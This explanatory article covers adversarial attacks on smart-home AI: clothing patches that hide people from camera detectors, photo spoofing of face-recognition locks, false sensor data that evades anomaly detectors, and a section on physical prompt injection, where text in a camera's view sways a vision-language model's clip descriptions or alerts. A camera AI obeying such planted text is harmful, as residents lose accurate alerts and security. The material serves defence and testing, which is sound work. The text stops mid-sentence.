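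A home camera usually handles a visitor in stages. Movement in the picture, or a separate infrared sensor, starts a recording. A person detector draws boxes around the things it recognises and gives each box a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Some products then compare any face with the faces the owner has enrolled. Finally, the software sends an alert or, if it controls a lock, unlocks the door.

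| Stage | What goes wrong | What the resident notices |
|---|---|---|
| Motion trigger | The camera does not react to movement | No clip and no alert, unless the camera records continuously |
| Person detection | The model misses the person or labels them as something else | Perhaps a clip, but no "person" alert |
| Face matching | The model fails to recognise a resident | An "unfamiliar face" alert, or a door that stays locked |
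| Face matching | The model takes a stranger for a resident | An alert with the wrong name, or an open door |
| Alert | The internet connection fails | Nothing until someone checks the camera |

*AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) tested the person detector in a Wyze home camera, which alerts the owner only if a person scores above 0.5. When someone held a printed picture of a car in front of themselves, the camera reported a vehicle with a score of 0.87 and no person. With the car digitally blanked out, the person scored 0.82. A picture of a dog lowered the person's score from 0.81 when blanked out to 0.45, just too low for an alert. The blanked-out pictures covered the same part of the body, so the printed objects must have caused the drop.

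Slight changes in distance or angle could alter the result, and Tracey and colleagues considered the pictures too unreliable for a real attack. They had also taken control of the camera's software and could edit its settings to suppress alerts or make it label a person as a parcel, so an intruder with the same control would not need a picture.

### How a patch hides a person

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that someone wears or attaches to an object. Most perturbations have to be subtle, but a patch can be as garish as the attacker likes. In a slightly simplified version of the formula in Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the attacker looks for the patch p that minimises

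the average of c(A(x, p, t)) over many pictures x and conditions t, plus λ × R(p)

Here A pastes the patch onto the person in picture x under conditions t, such as a certain size, tilt and brightness, and c is the detector's confidence that a person is present. R measures how abruptly neighbouring colours change, and λ sets how much smoothness matters, since printers and cameras lose fine detail. The attacker usually starts with random colours, and has to work on a surrogate model if they lack white-box access.

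As far as they knew, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé were the first to attempt this kind of attack against person detectors (*Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, 2019). Their patch also worked on camera when held up on a piece of cardboard. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) points out that such patches work only when they face the camera. Researchers therefore began covering whole garments with patterns.

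One of the newest designs, from *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), covers a T-shirt and trousers with a camouflage-like pattern. It hid the wearer in an average of 86.2% of test images across several detectors, while the 2019 patch hid the wearer in 12.6% against one of them. The test images showed computer-generated figures in street scenes from a driving dataset, so the view differs from that of a camera above a front door.

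### What happens in front of a real camera

Three recent studies put patches in front of real cameras. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), Bagley, Meakin and colleagues showed each patch on a screen attached to life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that only the pattern changed between tests. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), Yan, Hu and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 cm square and ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Zheng, Sun and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with an iPhone. They report average precision, a score that reaches 100% when a detector finds every person and nothing else.

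| Study | Distance | Horizontal angle | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | 2–9 m | Up to 45° either side | Controlled | Effect generally faded with distance, with erratic jumps |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.5–1.5 m | 0° and 30° either side | Offices and corridors | Strongest at 1–1.5 m and head-on |
| Zheng, Sun and colleagues | Up to 9 m | Up to 90° either side | Five levels | Average precision rose from 60% close up to 85% at 9 m; attacks weakened in brighter light |

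Yan and colleagues' "far-range" distance is 1.5 metres, close enough for a visitor to touch the doorbell, so their results provide no evidence about a camera watching a driveway. Zheng, Sun and colleagues covered more conditions, but with only 18 frames per patch (540 in total).

Bagley and colleagues also tried their patches on real people, and the patches failed in most of the tests where the wearer moved or turned. They had designed the patches for an old detector, YOLOv2. In digital tests, their best patch cut that detector's average precision to 16%, but a large, newer detector, YOLOv5x, still scored 78%. A patch of random colours left YOLOv5x at 88%, so the patch's design accounted for only ten points of the drop. When they used a real camera to test the patches on other detectors, the results were too poor to report.

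How well clothing can fool a camera also depends on the detector. In a comparison in *VFACamou* (2026), one attack's success rate ranged from 5% to 62% across detectors. A burglar seldom knows which detector a camera uses, and an update may replace it.

A camera also gets more than one chance to notice someone. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that success on single frames is a poor measure of an attack on a system that follows people over time. Suppose that clothing hides its wearer in 86.2% of frames and the camera analyses 20 frames as they walk up the path. If the frames were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all of them would be

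0.862²⁰ ≈ 5%

Successive frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher. It would also be higher if the camera waited for several detections before sending an alert.

Defences exist, but many are too slow for a home camera or fail against an attacker who adapts to them. In a comparison by Zheng, Sun and colleagues, one of the most effective defences took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a visitor to get indoors. Others took less than a tenth of a second.

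Very few of these experiments involve consumer products. The Wyze test dates from 2024, and there appears to be no published patch test on a named home camera from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent demonstration was in August 2026, when security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern past a Flock street camera. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Finding the pattern took 31 million attempts, and a single public demonstration does not give a success rate. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* says that, without serious testing, the clothing already on sale is "mostly security theater".

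### When a burglar would gain from a patch

Burglars have simpler options, and most of them also spoil the recording.

| Method | Effect on the person alert | Effect on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the face | Usually none | Hides the face but not build, clothing or movement |
| Stay out of view | No alert | No recording |
| Use darkness | May prevent it beyond the range of the camera's infrared light | Poor or empty picture |
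| Shine a light into the lens | May prevent it | Washed-out picture |
| Cover or turn the camera | May come too late to prevent it | Ends it, but may leave footage of the approach |
| Wear a patch | Prevents it if the patch works | None, so the footage shows the burglar and the patch |

Darkness also makes patches less effective. Many cameras switch at night to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the colours and patterns of dyed clothing largely disappear in this light, so a printed patch would probably disappear too. They fooled a detector with tapes that look bright or dark in infrared. A burglar would therefore need different clothing for day and night, unless the camera has a spotlight and films in colour.

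Detection software may miss a person who is in the camera's view. In Shams, *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, the confidence scores of two common detectors varied greatly with where in the frame a person stood. Owners can check for weak spots by walking every route to the door and noting which ones don't trigger an alert.

A patch helps a burglar most when they can't avoid the camera, it alerts only for people, and the owner would respond at once. The burglar would still need to cover their face, because the camera may keep the recording. A patch is more useful if the camera deletes clips in which it detects no person, because a missed detection also erases the evidence.

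The pattern can also attract neighbours' attention. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes a T-shirt designed to avoid this, which looks plain black until built-in heaters reveal the pattern. Such effort makes more sense for someone who has to pass the same camera often, such as a stalker or a household member who wants to leave unnoticed. A household member who receives the alerts could test which clothes work, though they could probably mute the notifications instead.

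### Face recognition on doorbells and locks

A doorbell with face recognition normally only tells the owner who is outside. If it mistakes a stranger for the owner's sister, it gives the owner the wrong name, and the owner may let the stranger in. A face-recognition lock that makes the same error unlocks the door itself. A doorbell becomes equally risky if the owner sets it to unlock the door or disarm the alarm when it recognises a resident.

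Some smart locks with face recognition can be opened with a photograph. SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo* describes tests by consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, in which one tester enrolled their face and another opened the lock with a photo of them. Wei Mingran of the China Smart Home Testing Centre said some manufacturers lower the matching threshold so that the door opens faster. SAYS does not report how many locks accepted a photo, but it does report that 12 of the 30 popular locks tested opened with a copied backup card, which bypasses face recognition.

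Some face-recognition locks are harder to fool. A reviewer for the home-improvement site Bob Vila could not open a Lockly Visage with a photo or by having someone who looked similar try it. Such an informal test is weak evidence, because even if ten attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 26%.

The owner's phone may be an easier target than the lock. Biometric Update reports that printed photos fooled 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that the UK consumer group Which? had tested since October 2022. According to Which?, Android does not let apps use the weakest class of face unlock to sign users in or confirm important actions. But Which?'s *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* points out that many apps stay logged in once the phone is unlocked. If the smart home app is one of them and needs no further check, a photo of the owner could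 open the front door.

### Photographs, masks and deepfakes

In a presentation attack, someone shows a sensor an imitation of a real person. The cheapest kind is a printed photo. A video on a phone or tablet adds blinking and head movements, which can defeat a check that looks only for motion. He et al. note that family members, flatmates and guests can easily find photos of a resident or secretly film that person.

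Depth checks reject printed photos and faces shown on screens, because paper and screens are flat. A face-recognition lock can measure depth by projecting a pattern of infrared dots and detecting how the face distorts it, or by comparing the views from two lenses. An infrared camera also helps because an ordinary screen gives off little infrared light, so a face displayed on it looks dark. A three-dimensional mask can pass a simple depth check, and detecting one requires finer cues such as how skin reflects light or how the face moves.

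A deepfake can animate a single photo so that the face blinks or turns on request. A deepfake played on a screen is still flat, so it has the same weakness as any other video. An attacker could bypass the depth and infrared sensors through false data injection.

Hardware limits what software can check. Samsung's *Use pictures to unlock when locked by Face Recognition* (2022) explains that the company's older phones examined only one camera frame and so could not stop every spoofing attempt. Samsung advised owners not to use face recognition where they needed high security.

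### How testers count errors

A lock that never confuses two people may still accept a photograph, so testers measure the two errors separately. The last three measures below come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for presentation-attack testing.

| Measure | What is in front of the sensor | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | A stranger showing their own face | Wrong matches |
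| False reject rate | An enrolled resident | Failed matches |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | A photo, video or mask | Fakes that the liveness check accepts as real |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | A real person | People whom the liveness check rejects as fake |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | A fake of an enrolled resident | Fakes that get past the whole system |

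Testers report APCER for each type of fake, because an average can hide a serious weakness. A lock that accepts none of 100 photos but 30 of 100 masks has an average error rate of 15%, even though an attacker with a mask succeeds 30% of the time.

Small false-accept rates add up. A voluntary European standard for phones, cited by Which?, says that two-dimensional face recognition should not be fooled more than once in 50,000 times. Suppose that a lock has a false-accept rate p of 1 in 50,000 and scans everyone who comes to the door, ten people a day. The chance of at least one false match in n comparisons is

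1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over a year, there are 3,650 visits, so the chance is about 7%. If the lock compares each visitor with four enrolled residents, it makes 14,600 comparisons and the chance rises to about 25%.

Most of these visitors would not be trying to get in, although the door might unlock without anyone noticing. The calculation also assumes that comparisons are independent, but a lock that rejected a courier yesterday will probably reject them again today, while it may repeatedly accept a resident's brother. Scanning only after someone touches the lock reduces the number of comparisons.

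A deliberate attacker has much better odds. If a photograph works 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 10%. If the lock allows five attempts a day and never warns the owner, a month of trying raises this to 95%. A lock should therefore require a PIN after a few failures and notify the owner, however good its face recognition is.

### Text that a camera reads as an instruction

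Some newer camera services describe clips using a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. The model can also read a sign, a parcel label or the writing on a T-shirt, so anyone who can place text in view may be able to attempt prompt injection without sending a message.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks that use text placed in view of a camera on a small ground vehicle. The attack needed no access to the model and used a search to choose where to put the text. It succeeded more than 80% of the time, including when distance, lighting and text angle changed and when the image had motion blur. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines the same risk for smart glasses, where misleading text could send a wearer the wrong way.

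Neither study tested a home camera. A doorbell camera films visitors close up, so text on a sign would often be readable, but the attacker would have to guess how the service prompts its model and uses the output. If the model only writes a summary, a sign might make it leave out a visitor or describe them as a delivery driver. The owner could still find this out by watching the clip, which would also show the sign. The risk is greater if the model decides which clips to keep or whether to send an alert, and greater still if it can control other devices. Manufacturers can limit the damage by having a separate detector send person alerts, regardless of the model's description.

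### Robot vacuums

A robot vacuum navigates with several sensors. A bump sensor detects contact, and many models measure distances with a laser (LiDAR). The software combines these measurements into a map while estimating the robot's position on it.

*Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) seems to report the only published attack tested on an actual household vacuum. A person held cardboard against the bump sensor of a Neato Botvac D5 whenever the vacuum reached an invisible boundary. The vacuum treated the area beyond as impassable and stayed within the smaller space. The cardboard did not completely fool the laser, which still measured parts of the room on the other side.

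Attacks on LiDAR itself come from research on cars and other robots. *MirrorDrift* (2026) caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres in a test with an advanced car sensor, by swinging a mirror so that its reflections created false points in the laser's measurements. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) fired laser pulses at a moving sensor unit resembling a mobile robot, and caused large position errors in nearly every trial with three mapping programs. The attack needed a tracking camera and a motorised turntable to keep the laser on target.

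A six-metre error would put a vacuum in the wrong room on its own map, but these results do not show that household models would make such an error. Many household models also use wheel sensors and cameras, which could limit or reveal it. There also appear to be no published tests of adversarial patches against a vacuum's obstacle recognition.

Deceiving a robot vacuum would usually result in an uncleaned room or a damaged cable, and someone inside the home can keep the vacuum out of a room by closing the door. A stranger has more to gain from accessing its camera and floor plan, which the DJI Romo flaw exposed.

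## What happens when false readings reach the home's automation?

If a home wrongly registers someone as present, it may turn up the heating, disarm the alarm and unlock a door within seconds, because most automation rules act on a reading without checking it. The rule responds the same way whether the false reading came from a model's mistake, an adversarial example or a forged message. The harm depends on what the household has set that reading to control.

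| What the rule controls | False "somebody is home" | False "nobody is home" |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | Heats an empty house | Lets the house go cold around a resident |
| Lighting | Wastes electricity | Leaves someone in the dark |
| Alarm | Disarms while a burglar is inside | Arms, then goes off when the resident moves |
| Lock | Unlocks for a resident who is not there | Locks out someone who is in the garden |

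One false reading can also start a chain of actions. *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes a home where opening the front door starts a "home mode", which unlocks the back door. An attacker who controls the front door's contact sensor can unlock the back door by falsely reporting that the front door has opened, which is called event spoofing. In event masking, the attacker suppresses the report of a real event. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (Ozmen, Song and colleagues) gives the example of a rule that unlocks the door when the fire alarm sounds. If an attacker masks the alarm's message, the door stays locked during a fire.

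Households could look for dangerous chains of routines before anything goes wrong. *Knox* (2026) presents software that checks whether a home's routines, including several running at once, could break a safety rule. The software does not establish whether a sensor reading is true, so that still requires another method.

An attacker who can control a device directly does not need false readings. CS Hub's *Are smart devices cyber secure?* describes an intruder who set Samantha Westmoreland's thermostat to 90°F (32°C) and spoke to her and her partner through their kitchen camera. Google blamed a password that had leaked in a data breach. The supermarket refrigeration attackers also sent commands directly, and prompt injection makes an assistant send the commands. False readings are more useful to someone who can reach a sensor but not the controls, or who wants the home's behaviour to look normal.

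### Invented readings and adversarial examples

Unlike an adversarial example, which depends on a mistake by the model, false data injection can succeed even when the model or rule works perfectly. Someone who controls a presence sensor's data link can send a false "occupied" reading.

The difference becomes less clear if the home has an anomaly detector, a model that learns what the household's readings normally look like and flags unusual ones. The attacker's false readings must then also work as adversarial examples, because the model has to class them as normal. Even older, simpler checks force an attacker to choose false readings carefully. *Neural Network-Based Detection and Multi-Class Classification of FDI Attacks in Smart Grid* (2025), which covers home energy networks, describes forged meter readings believable enough to pass conventional tests for bad data.

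### Searching for false readings that look normal

In *SHATTER*, Haque, Ngouen and colleagues (2023) studied how much an attacker could add to a household's energy bill without triggering such a detector. Their heating and ventilation controller tracks each resident's room and activity and adjusts the airflow to match. In their model, the most demanding activity in the kitchen costs 2.69 cents a minute, compared with 0.135 cents in the living room. If an attacker reports that someone in the living room is cooking, that person's share of the cost rises about twentyfold.

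The detector learns when each resident usually enters a room and how long they stay. It groups similar visits and draws a boundary around each group on a chart of arrival time against length of stay. A 25-minute visit to the bathroom at 2 pm might fall inside a boundary, while a three-hour visit would fall outside and raise an alarm.

Haque and colleagues then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find the false schedule that

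maximises energy cost, with every false visit (t₁, t₂) inside a learned boundary.

Each resident must also be in exactly one place at a time, and the false temperature and carbon dioxide readings must fit the false schedule. Searching a whole day minute by minute would take too long, so the solver works on ten minutes at a time and joins the results.

The schedules came from ARAS, a dataset that records 27 activities over a month in two homes with two residents each. Haque and colleagues calculated the energy costs with their own model. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the controller and the detector and could alter the sensor readings, but could not tamper with the controller or the wiring to its fans and vents.

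| What the false readings had to get past | Monthly cost, House A | Monthly cost, House B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $776 | $519 |
| Detector using DBSCAN | $550 | $300 |
| Detector using k-means | $745 | $455 |

House A's cost was $245 without an attack, so false readings more than doubled it even with the better detector. Haque and colleagues say the learned detector halves the attack's impact. Their table shows smaller reductions in total cost: 29% and 42% with DBSCAN, and only 4% and 12% with k-means.

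DBSCAN and k-means are two ways of grouping the visits. When Haque and colleagues tested the detectors on simpler attacks from earlier work, k-means was more accurate for three of the four residents. But the solver could do far more damage against k-means, which puts every visit in a group, including unusual ones, and so makes the boundaries too wide. A detector's score on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against an adaptive attacker. The same caution applies to *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection in Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning* (Feng and Nekouei, 2025), which reports high accuracy for a neural network tested on simulated attacks.

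Using inaudible voice commands to turn on appliances in rooms where nobody would notice added another $125 a month in House A and $60 in House B. These amounts fell to $34 and $5 if the attacker could alter readings from just two of the four rooms, but only to $93 and $51 if the attacker was limited to three of the 13 appliances. A manufacturer would therefore gain more from protecting the occupancy readings than from protecting every appliance.

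Haque and colleagues also built a 1/24-scale model house, with light bulbs standing in for people and appliances. In a test using one hour of recorded activity, they altered messages sent to the controller, and energy use rose by 78%. The controller wrongly registered both residents as cooking, so it cooled the empty kitchen while the rooms they were in grew warmer. The experiment did not measure how uncomfortable the residents would have been.

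Attackers are unlikely to have complete knowledge of the detector, but they may not need it. An attacker with only half the data used to train the DBSCAN detector still raised House A's cost to $461. Research on power grids also suggests partial knowledge can be enough. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), false readings designed to respect the grid's physics evaded detectors 78% to 89% of the time, depending on how many sensors the attacker controlled. Against the most effective detector in each run, they evaded detection 73% of the time, compared with 4% for a standard adversarial method. The physics of a grid are better documented than one family's habits, so these rates may not apply to a home.

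Few people would tamper with every sensor in a house for a month just to add $300 to a bill. Using the same method to hide a change in someone's routine would be more worrying. If a frail resident stopped moving, an attacker could send false readings that look like an afternoon nap.

### Controlling only some of the sensors

Some systems use data fusion, which combines many sensors' readings into one decision. In *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 sensors reporting to a model that chose between two answers. The attacker controlled some of the sensors and could see the model's decisions but not how it reached them. The attacker used 2,000 examples to train a neural network to predict the decision from the controlled sensors alone, then altered those sensors' readings when the decision seemed uncertain.

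With eight sensors, the attack reversed the decision in 83% of attempts at the best confidence setting and in 72% at another. These rates count only the times the attacker chose to act, so the attack reversed a smaller share of all decisions. The readings were random numbers drawn from two bell curves, so the result is evidence about data fusion in general, not about any home product.

A minority of sensors can be enough to swing a vote. For example, if 20 sensors vote, 11 votes decide, and eight sensors always vote for the wrong answer, only three of the 12 honest sensors have to make a mistake. If each honest sensor independently errs 10% of the time, the wrong answer wins about 11% of votes. If difficult conditions raise that error rate to 20%, it wins about 44%. An attacker who waits for difficult conditions therefore succeeds much more often than one who attacks at random times.

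Few homes have 20 sensors detecting the same thing. A hallway might have a motion sensor, a door contact and a camera, so controlling two of them would give an attacker a majority. An attacker would also seldom end up with exactly eight of 20 devices. A flaw in one manufacturer's products might give them every device of that brand, and control of the hub, which collects the readings and runs the rules, might give them everything. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the model's decisions private so that an attacker cannot learn from them, but that is difficult in a home, where anyone nearby can see the lights come on.

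### Checking an event against its physical traces

When a door closes, it makes a noise, shakes the wall and changes the air pressure. Birnbach and colleagues developed Peeves, a system that uses these traces to check whether a reported event really happened. They set up an office as a smart home with 48 sensors and ran the experiment for two weeks while four people worked there. They recorded 2,773 events of 22 types, including doors opening, lights switching on and people using the coffee machine.

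For each type of event, Peeves learns which sensors react and when. Light levels changed mostly before the office door closed, while accelerometers reacted in the four seconds afterwards. The software calculates features such as the highest and average reading, relative to the moments before, and rates each feature by

(H(event) − H(event | feature)) / H(event)

where H is the uncertainty about whether the event happened. A score of 1 means that the feature removes all the uncertainty. Peeves keeps features that score above 0.4 and feeds them to a linear model. Some useful sensors were in unexpected places. A pressure sensor inside the fridge, for example, was very good at detecting the office door closing.

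Peeves separated real from fake events perfectly for nine of the 22 types. The table shows how many real events it wrongly rejected when set to catch 99.9% of fakes sent at random times.

| Reported event | Real events tested | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 179 | 0 |
| Fridge opened | 28 | 0 |
| Light on | 25 | 0 |
| Window opened | 24 | 1 |
| Window closed | 24 | 8 |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 15 |
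| Radiator off | 21 | 21 |

A radiator cools too gradually to leave a clear trace when it switches off. The good results also come from small samples. With no rejections among 25 light events, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 11%.

An attacker who can read the sensors live could choose a better moment to send a fake event. With Peeves set to catch 99% of randomly timed fakes, such an attacker could make a false "fridge closed" succeed 56% of the time, after a typical wait of about eight minutes. A false "door opened" succeeded only 2% of the time, because most traces of a real door opening appear after the event, too late to help the attacker time the fake.

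Peeves assumes that the hub and the sensors used for checking are honest, and it does not look for masked events. A follow-up, *Haunted house* (2022), covers masking and finds that for 11 of the 22 event types, Peeves-style checks can catch most masking attacks without false alarms. This result is much weaker than the one for spoofing, although masking is more dangerous for someone who relies on a fall alarm. The paper also shows that a single model is vulnerable if an attacker can alter the sensors used for checking, and it proposes a safer way to combine those sensors.

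Another weakness, which Ozmen and colleagues found in 2023, is that different events can leave similar traces. If a television and a lamp both brighten a room, an attacker can wait for someone to turn on the television and then report that the lamp is on. The light sensor's reading matches the false report, so any rule that depends on the lamp runs. Events can also hide each other's traces, as when an air conditioner cools a room while an oven heats it.

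When researchers rebuilt Peeves in a studio flat and a patient room, an attacker could evade 67% of its event checks. The two rooms had 16 sensors between them, far fewer than the original office, so confusion between events was more likely. Training the software on combinations of events stopped 40% of the attacks. Moving four sensors stopped the rest, though a household could easily undo that protection by rearranging the furniture.

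A camera can replace many of these sensors. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Fu, Du and colleagues trained a model to judge whether an object had changed between two pictures, for example from a closed door to an open one. In a week-long test with 21 devices in two homes, it detected 99.24% of fake events in one home and 97.23% in the other. It raised up to two false alarms a day in each home. At that rate, a household could get more than 700 a year, possibly without ever being attacked. The camera's images also have to be genuine, and it needs a view of the rooms, which many residents would not accept in a bedroom or bathroom.

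### When two sensors fail together

Suppose that a motion sensor misses 10% of intruders and a door contact misses 5%. If the alarm goes off when either detects someone and their failures are independent, an intruder gets past both with probability

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

Letting either sensor trigger the alarm on its own increases false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces them but raises the miss rate to 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

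Now suppose that both sensors report through the same hub, which is offline or under an attacker's control 2% of the time. The chance of a miss becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025, or 1 in 40.

The shared hub makes the system five times as likely to miss an intruder. Adding a third sensor that misses 10% of intruders lowers the chance of a miss only to about 2.05%, because that sensor uses the same hub. If an attacker controls the hub, the chance of a miss is close to 100% however many sensors report to it.

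Sensors can share other weaknesses, such as a radio frequency that a burglar can jam, a manufacturer's login or a power supply. Two sensors of different types on the same Wi-Fi network are therefore less independent than they look. A door contact wired to its own siren would still work if the network failed.

Records kept outside the hub can also help explain an incident afterwards. *SEAL-DT* (2026) simulates an investigation of an unauthorised door opening followed by tampering with the door sensor. Investigators compare device events with the router's traffic records, and the two only partly overlap. If the hub's log shows a door opening but the router recorded no message from the sensor, someone may have inserted the event at the hub. This check works only if the sensor's messages pass through the router.

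### False readings that protect residents

Residents can also use false readings to protect their privacy. Many homes run their rules on a trigger-action platform, an online service such as IFTTT that receives sensor events and sends back commands. The platform needs those events to run the rules, but it could also use them to work out when people cook, sleep or go out. *Activity Recognition Protection for IoT Trigger-Action Platforms* (Aghvamipanah, Amini and colleagues, 2024) proposes PTAP, which hides these activities by mixing fake events with the real ones.

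A trusted device in the home, called a privacy mediator, sits between the sensors and the platform. It passes on every real event unchanged and adds fake readings that make the platform's model misclassify the activity. It calculates these readings using a surrogate model. The mediator also keeps copies of the household's automation rules, so it can predict which commands the fake readings will trigger and block those commands. For example, one rule turns off the cooker if its voltage exceeds 240 volts. When the mediator changes the apparent voltage from 238.25 to 240.57 volts, the platform orders the cooker off, and the mediator blocks the command.

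Aghvamipanah and colleagues tested PTAP on four working weeks of data from one person in a flat with 236 sensors. PTAP added a universal perturbation that cut one model's accuracy in recognising the person's activity from about 91% to 6%. The same kind of perturbation cut the accuracy of three other models from 78–94% to 4–9%.

The 6% figure overstates the protection. The resident was computing in the office for about 67% of the recorded minutes, so a platform that ignored the sensors and always guessed "office computing" would be right far more often. Aghvamipanah and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with labelled data could train its model to recognise activities despite much of the noise. They consider this unlikely because only the resident knows the true labels, but the models in their tests were trained on labelled data from that resident.

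The universal perturbation added about 160 fake readings a minute, although the models used only 196 sensors. Aghvamipanah and colleagues checked that the automation rules still worked using a different method, which added much less noise. In that simulated test, 5,096 fake readings triggered 42 unwanted actions over a day, and the mediator blocked all of them. They did not show that the mediator works equally well with the noise that produced the 6% result. The mediator also cannot block an email that the platform sends directly, so PTAP adds no fake readings to the sensors that trigger such emails.

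Confusing the platform's activity recognition does no harm to a resident who only wants the platform to switch the lights. If the platform also watches for falls or long periods without movement, the fake readings could be dangerous. Although the mediator can discard a false command, it cannot raise an alarm that the platform missed. PTAP adds fake readings to sensors that have sent nothing new in the past minute, so a resident lying motionless on the floor could appear to be moving around the flat. As with GRAW, which disrupts Wi-Fi sensing to protect privacy, the household would have to exempt its safety monitor, for example by giving it the original readings before they reach the mediator.

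## How much resilience can a smart home product claim?

A manufacturer can truthfully claim only that its product withstood particular attacks under particular conditions, because its tests don't cover every possible attack. Showing that the model is robust, meaning that it keeps giving the right answer when someone alters its input, also doesn't show that the home is resilient. A resilient home keeps residents safe even when the model is wrong.

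### What a claim has to state

If the maker of a voice-controlled lock advertised that "our AI blocks deepfake voices", nobody could check the claim, because it leaves out the details that decide whether an attack works.

| A claim must state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The attacker | A former partner has hours of voice messages to clone, while a stranger may have none |
| The access | Someone who can edit a sensor's data succeeds far more often than someone who can only transmit radio signals |
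| The delivery conditions | A recording that wakes an assistant from half a metre often fails from across the room |
| The failure counted | Waking an assistant is less serious than opening a door |
| The number of trials | Ten attempts leave the true success rate very uncertain |
| The software version | The Devil's Whisper attack stopped working when Siri changed |

A testable version of the slogan, again with invented figures, might read:

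> In November 2026, outside testers attacked version 4.2 of the lock's software and version 11 of the online voice model. They knew how the voice check works. They had 15 seconds of clear speech from each of 30 enrolled adults, cloned the voices with public tools and played the clones from 1 metre away in a quiet room. They made ten attempts with each cloned voice, and the lock opened in none of the 300. The lock refused 4% of 1,000 genuine commands from the same people.

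The last sentence is necessary because a lock that rejects every voice would also reject every cloned voice. The rest lets a consumer group repeat the test and lets a buyer see what the testers left out, such as children's voices and replays of real recordings.

### What a clean result proves

If an attack has a true success rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

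p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts without a success | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a flatmate who tried 20 times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. A single success in the 100 trials would raise the upper limit to about 4.7%.

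The 300 attempts on the lock used only 30 voices, which weakens them as evidence. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 1%. But perhaps cloning works nearly every time for some voices and never for others. In the extreme case, repeating the test with the same voice adds nothing, so there are effectively only 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%. The right figure is somewhere in between. Testing 300 people once each would give better evidence than testing 30 people ten times, and the same applies to rooms and individual devices.

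This arithmetic applies only to the type of attack tested. The 300 failed clones are not evidence that the product would resist a laser aimed at the microphone or someone who has the owner's password.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

A defence can also score well because the attack was not designed to defeat it. Chen and colleagues' attention monitor, for example, caught far fewer hidden audio instructions after the researchers adjusted the recordings to avoid it. A useful test therefore involves an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

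In practice, the testers include the defence in the search. If D measures how suspicious an input looks to the defence, they look for the perturbation δ that minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + λ × D(x + δ)

The first term is small when the model f outputs t, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second is small when the defence doesn't detect the attack, and λ sets the balance between the two. Testers try several values of λ because the defence detects the attack if λ is too low, and the model doesn't output t if λ is too high.

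A failed attack may only mean that the search for an input that fools the model was poor, and testers can check for this. The attack's success rate should rise as testers allow larger changes to the input, and should approach 100% when the attack can replace the whole input. If the attack still fails then, something is wrong with it. Testers should also run the search for longer and start it from several points.

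Some defences, such as rounding the model's scores, only hide the gradients that a white-box attacker uses to find inputs that fool the model. Those inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them with a surrogate model or a search that uses only the model's final answers. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image models and found that seven relied on hiding gradients in some way. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

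A manufacturer should publish the result of the most successful attack, because an attacker will use that one and an average over several attacks would hide it.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences replace repeated testing with a mathematical proof, but Gopalakrishnan and Hailes explain that the proof covers only perturbations within a set bound. The standard proof for randomised smoothing, one such defence, comes from a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter.

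The method takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and the noise for each value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the model gives the leading label to at least a share p₁ of the noisy copies, and gives any other label to at most a share p₂. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

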